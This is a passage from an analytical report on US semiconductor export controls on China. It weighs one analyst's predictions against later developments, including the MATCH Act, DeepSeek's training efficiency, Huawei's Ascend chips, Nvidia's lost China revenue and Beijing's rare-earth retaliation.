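Lu said many analysts thought China would need ten years to build something like ASML's most advanced machines "in a more optimistic scenario", and might never do it entirely with domestic technology. Beijing had set an earlier date in an official 2015 roadmap, which called for Chinese immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030.

By CSIS's count, Chinese toolmakers supplied only 9.6% of the chipmaking equipment bought in China in 2023, almost all of it for older chips. China's main lithography company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, was more than fifteen years behind its Dutch and Japanese rivals. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion DUV machine from a Shanghai start-up, which suggests that China missed the first target for machines ready for regular production.

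China may develop EUV machines sooner than the analysts expected. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype early that year. It produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Even 2030 would be only seven years after Lu spoke. But ASML needed almost two decades to get from its first prototype to commercial production, so ten years could still be about right for machines reliable enough for a factory. The prototype also used parts from older ASML machines and from Japanese suppliers, so China has not yet disproved the second half of the estimate.

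### The MATCH Act

For now, Chinese factories depend on the foreign machines they already own. According to the Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), these include hundreds of Dutch immersion machines that need constant servicing by ASML. To use that dependence, members of Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, in April 2026. It would give allies a deadline to adopt American restrictions. If an ally missed the deadline, the United States would apply its own rules to that ally's companies, on the grounds that their machines rely on American technology.

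The bill would cover all immersion DUV machines, whereas existing controls covered only some (van Gerven, 2026, *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*). Allies would have 150 days to comply, although the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) allowed 240. The amendment would have covered foreign-made equipment with any controlled American content if it was going to an advanced Chinese factory.

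Servicing may matter more than new sales. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep staff permanently at their customers' factories, and that some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without them. ChinaTalk is less certain, because most of these engineers are Chinese and could change employers. Spare parts would be harder to replace, especially for lithography. A Chinese company might supply the lasers, but if the ASML machines failed, advanced chipmaking in China could stop for years. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that negotiators have since softened the bill's restrictions on servicing. ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines but would not face an outright ban.

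The bill would largely replace the bargaining Lu described in 2023 with compulsion, and the allies object. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said he would ask the US administration not to enforce the bill if Congress passed it, according to Stan's *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (2026). At a meeting on 30 November, Germany, France and three other EU countries backed the Dutch position. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said afterwards that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026).

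ChinaTalk predicts that the alliances will survive the dispute and points out that years of negotiation have not closed the servicing gap. But when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from working on a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982, their governments ordered them to continue, and the administration gave up within months.

By early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, with the approval of Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, then announced a direct appeal to Congress. Lu has made no known comment on the bill.

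## Effects on Chinese AI and costs to US firms

In late 2022, Lu called the controls "quite effective" based on their expected effect on Chinese supercomputers. She told Moran that some of these machines had outperformed American and Japanese ones, but that the controls would create an "upstream crisis" for Beijing. She expected China to lose much, if not all, of that advantage in the coming years.

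Nobody outside China can fully check this forecast. Chinese machines led the TOP500, the standard public ranking of supercomputers, from 2013 until 2018, when an American machine overtook them. A Japanese machine later took the lead. Researchers reported that two Chinese supercomputers passed a quintillion calculations a second in 2021, a year before the first American machine did so in the ranking, but their operators never submitted them. The number of Chinese machines on the list fell from 162 in November 2022 to 63 two years later. Chinese operators had almost stopped submitting new machines by then, so the drop may not reflect the decline Lu predicted. The two machines from 2021 also ran on processors designed in China, so a ban on Nvidia's chips would not have stopped them. The controls could hurt such projects mainly by preventing Chinese designers from having their chips made in foreign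 factories.

### DeepSeek

By January 2025 Lu was more sceptical. DeepSeek had just released its V3 model, and she told GZERO Media that this proved it was "possible to build a quality model with less advanced chips". Six days after GZERO published her comments, DeepSeek released R1, which it had built by training V3 to reason step by step. R1 matched some of the best American models, and on 27 January Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value. Lu then said in GZERO Media that DeepSeek "shines a spotlight on the limits of the US export control system". She added that regulators had failed to anticipate how the technology would evolve.

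DeepSeek saved computing power in several ways. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The work of training depends on the parameters in use:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters in use × tokens

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have needed 18 times as many. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, and scheduled the work so that the H800's slow links seldom held up the calculations.

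The company reported using 2,048 H800s for about 57 days, or 2.8 million chip-hours in total. Meta's Llama 3.1, a comparable American model from 2024, took 11 times as many chip-hours on H100s. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, V3's training cost $5.6 million. This widely quoted figure leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips.

Some people concluded that clever engineering had beaten the controls. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) said US policy swung within a week from "extreme confidence" to "creeping self-doubt" about keeping the lead in AI. Others pointed out that the controls had barely affected the chips in question. Nvidia sold the H800 to China lawfully until October 2023, and it is slower than the H100 only in its links to other chips. Lu's phrase "less advanced chips" is therefore true in a narrow sense, and V3 is better evidence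 of a badly drawn threshold than of what a developer can do without good chips. DeepSeek may also have used banned H100s, a possibility that CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* examined.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, did not think that efficiency made up for the controls. He said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's. Efficient methods also help American developers, who can apply them to far more chips. Lu was right that regulators had not foreseen how much developers could save, but that does not show that the missing chips made no difference.

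### Chinese models and Huawei's chips

Chinese developers stayed close behind American ones. In May 2025, Recorded Future estimated that Chinese models trailed by three to six months, based on rankings in which people compare two models' answers. The research group Epoch AI used a wider set of tests and found an average lag of seven months since 2023.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes this small gap to three American inputs: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented abroad, and the answers of leading American models, which Chinese developers used to train their own (a method called distillation). The gap therefore does not prove that China can manage with its own chips. In November 2026 the US government and American AI companies acted against all three inputs, and Parekh expects the American lead to grow to about nine months. Tao (2026), in the state-run Global Times article *US signals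 tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, relayed a CNBC report that the gap could widen through 2027. The Chinese analysts Tao interviewed accepted that tighter controls could limit access to computing power, but thought that demand for cheap AI services would speed up the move to Chinese chips.

Huawei leads that move. Its Ascend 910C, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips in 2025, joins two pieces of silicon and performs about 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, roughly four fifths of the H100's speed. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 of the chips and calculates about 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system, but the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that it uses almost four times as much electricity. China has plenty of power, so the number of chips the system needs is a bigger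 handicap than the electricity it uses.

Huawei got those chips from foreign as well as Chinese factories. Government sources told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million of the silicon pieces for companies secretly buying for Huawei. That would be enough for a million 910Cs, or about 750,000 if a quarter fail during assembly, the rate industry sources gave CSIS at the time. Part of Huawei's apparent progress in 2025 therefore came from a breach of the controls.

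McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House, calculated in December 2025 that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and would be 17 times as powerful by late 2027. He also expected Huawei's total output of computing power, relative to Nvidia's, to fall from about 5% in 2025 to 2% in 2027. McGuire wants to keep the controls, and his forecasts depend on how fast SMIC can expand. But MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, also judged that Chinese chips did not yet match Nvidia's, even though Chinese models were closing in on American ones.

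The shortage has since affected the plans of China's largest technology companies. Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion after the remote-access rule of November 2026, according to *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). These warnings are some of the best evidence that the controls work, since neither company gains by alarming its investors. The timing is the reverse of Lu's first verdict, which was that the controls would be effective in the near term. In the first year Chinese companies could still buy the A800 and H800, and the pressure became much stronger once Washington had closed more of the gaps.

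### The military purpose

In 2023 Lu doubted that a lead in the newest chips brings much military benefit, since most weapons use old chips. She told the Technology Policy Institute that a big part of the official argument was the fear that American chips would power Chinese missiles in a war over Taiwan. But BIS said in the October 2022 rule that China was using supercomputers and AI to develop weapons, including nuclear weapons, and to speed up military planning.

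The Washington Post reported in 2021 that a Chinese military research centre was simulating hypersonic flight on a supercomputer whose processors came from TSMC. In January 2023 the Wall Street Journal found that China's main nuclear weapons laboratory had bought Intel and Nvidia chips at least a dozen times in two and a half years. A missile that carries a decades-old processor may therefore have been designed using much newer ones, and Lu's argument does not account for this.

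But the nuclear laboratory had been on the Entity List since 1997 and still got chips through resellers. A weapons laboratory needs far fewer chips than a leading AI developer, so small-scale smuggling can supply it. The controls have a better chance of slowing the training of the largest AI models, which takes tens of thousands of chips.

The military value of the controls depends on how much an army gains from having the best model. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's technology. If a model that is six months old is good enough for such uses, the American lead delays China's armed forces by about six months. The lead is worth more if small differences between models decide the outcome of cyberattacks or the speed of weapons research. Lu's doubt is strongest on this point because governments have published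 little evidence that would settle the question.

### Firms under pressure from both sides

Lu was more certain about the costs. She said chipmakers with factories in China were "stuck in between a rock and a hard place", because they had built plants to last 20 or 30 years and now had to wind them down. Part of the pressure came from the CHIPS Act of 2022, which set aside about $52 billion for the American chip industry. Companies that accept its subsidies cannot significantly expand advanced production in China for ten years.

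Beijing added to the pressure on US firms in May 2023, when it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from Micron. Micron said the ban put at risk about half of its sales to customers based in China and Hong Kong, or more than a tenth of its worldwide revenue.

American companies also worried that BIS would put their Chinese partners on the Entity List. The Chinese diplomat whose complaint Lu passed on exaggerated when he spoke of one new listing a day over two years. Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, told Congress in February 2023 that the list contained more than 600 Chinese organisations, about a quarter of them added under Biden. That is roughly one every five days.

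A company that petitions for removal from the list and loses has little further recourse, because the export control statute exempts BIS from the usual court review of agency decisions. The textile maker Changji Esquel sued anyway, and in 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend its listing. Diplomacy can work better, because a government can offer concessions that a company cannot. In November 2023, a month after Lu's interview, BIS removed a forensic institute of China's Ministry of Public Security as part of an agreement to cooperate against fentanyl.

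Lu also reported that Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, had argued at the White House in the summer of 2023 that the government was paying Intel to build factories while restricting sales to the customers who might fill them. She paraphrased his question as "Where do I find my clients?" The argument is sound, because a chip factory costs $15 billion or more and loses money if half its capacity goes unused. Gelsinger said publicly that China bought 25% to 30% of the industry's exports, and that Intel would need fewer factories without that market.

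Intel's accounts give Gelsinger's argument little support. China provided 27% of the company's revenue in 2023 and 29% in 2024, so Intel kept most of its Chinese customers. It still lost $18.8 billion in 2024 and postponed its new factory in Ohio until at least 2030. Intel had fallen behind TSMC in manufacturing, and few other chip designers wanted to use its plants. Gelsinger's successor, Lip-Bu Tan, said the company had invested too much, too soon, without enough demand. Tighter controls on ordinary processors could have done the damage Gelsinger feared, but BIS mostly restricted AI chips, and Intel sold few of those.

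### The AI diffusion rule

Lu objected to the costs the AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would impose beyond China, since even American-owned data centres abroad would need licences. The rule left 18 close allies free to buy AI chips and kept the ban on China and other countries under US arms embargoes. It put all other countries, including Mexico, Switzerland and Israel, in a middle tier and limited their purchases.

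For most middle-tier countries, BIS set the limit at a combined total processing performance of 790 million through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year did not count towards it. Large American cloud companies could apply for a general authorisation instead of a licence for each data centre, provided they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. Lu's description of the process as "onerous" was fair, because the companies had to meet security standards and report to BIS. But in her brief comment she left out the general authorisation, which BIS had designed for the American-owned data centres she mentioned.

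BIS wanted to prevent smuggling through third countries and to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said the rule would build "a trusted technology ecosystem around the world". Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University told GZERO Media that the rule might make smuggling to China harder, but could also damage American companies and relations with the allies in the middle tier.

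Nvidia called the rule "misguided" and said it would only weaken American competitiveness. The statement was unusually blunt for a company that, according to Fortune (2025), often left lobbying to trade associations. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, so nobody knows whether countries would have turned away from American chips as Lu predicted.

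The problem BIS had tried to solve remained. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) reported that Trump announced large AI deals with Gulf countries a week later, and that members of both parties feared China would get access to the chips. The November 2026 rule brought back licences for five countries, a much narrower measure than the one Lu had criticised.

### Lost sales

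For the first two years of the controls, Nvidia's sales to China grew quickly. The company's financial years end in late January, and its figures for China include Hong Kong:

| Financial year | Revenue from China | Share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $5.8 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $10.3 billion | 17% |
| 2025 | $17.1 billion | 13% |

The large losses came when the US began requiring a licence to export the H20 to China in April 2025. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use, since the H20 had few buyers outside China. Huang put the total lost revenue at $15 billion, according to *Jensen Huang Pressured by Senators Not to Meet Chinese AI Firms*. By October he was saying Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

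Estevez, who now works at the law firm Covington, rejected the argument that American innovation needs Chinese customers. "It's a big world out there," he said in Covington (2026), and companies could sell chips to data centres in many other places. Nvidia's results support him. Its quarterly revenue rose 103% in a year, Tao and Chi (2026) reported in *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel*. As long as other customers will buy every chip that TSMC can make, losing a Chinese sale costs Nvidia little beyond the stock it has already built. Lost sales would cost it more if demand for AI chips fell.

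Smaller suppliers have fewer alternatives. Economists led by Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied American companies whose Chinese customers became subject to US export restrictions. They used supply-chain records to identify these suppliers and compared their share prices with the levels expected from the wider market's movements. In the weeks after an announcement, the suppliers' shares lost about 2.5%, or $857 million for the average company and $130 billion in total. The suppliers later had lower revenue and fewer employees than similar firms. They also cut ties with Chinese customers that faced no restrictions, and the economists found no sign that the suppliers had found replacements at home or in friendly countries.

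The study supports Lu's view that the costs extend well beyond the sales the government forbids. But its totals come from share prices, so they reflect investors' fears as well as companies' losses. It also covers restrictions on particular Chinese organisations rather than the limits on AI chips.

### China's rare-earth controls

By 2025 American companies also faced Chinese retaliation. China dominates the processing of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, chips, cars and missiles, and this gave Beijing the leverage that Lu thought it lacked in 2022. Chatham House's *China's new restrictions on rare earth exports send a stark warning* (2025) described rules of 9 October 2025 that required licences to export rare-earth mining and processing technology. China also claimed authority over goods made abroad if they contained even small amounts of certain Chinese rare earths, much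 as Washington does with chips made on American machines.

Lu said in Swanson and Tobin (2025), *China's Rare Earth Restrictions Aim to Beat U.S. at Its Own Game*, that China's readiness to disrupt global supply chains "scares the rest of the world". Other experts in the article agreed that the rare earth rules could alarm China's trading partners. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, thought the rules might speed up the search for suppliers outside China. Lu had made a similar argument about the diffusion rule nine months earlier.

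The immediate trigger was an American measure of 29 September, which extended the Entity List to companies controlled by listed organisations. After Trump and Xi met on 30 October, each side suspended its new rules for a year. In a June 2026 essay for Perry World House, Sam Bresnick argued that the rare-earth controls had "spooked" Washington into a détente on technology and that it might be giving up a long-term advantage for short-term calm. If he is right, the earlier American controls did harm that does not appear in any company's accounts, because they encouraged China to develop leverage that later made Washington more cautious.

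Estevez expected the truce to prevent any significant change to US controls in 2026, but BIS issued the remote-access rule that November. Stan (2026) reported in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* that China promised "necessary measures" in reply. At the time, a deadline in the minerals deal was approaching and Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen within days.
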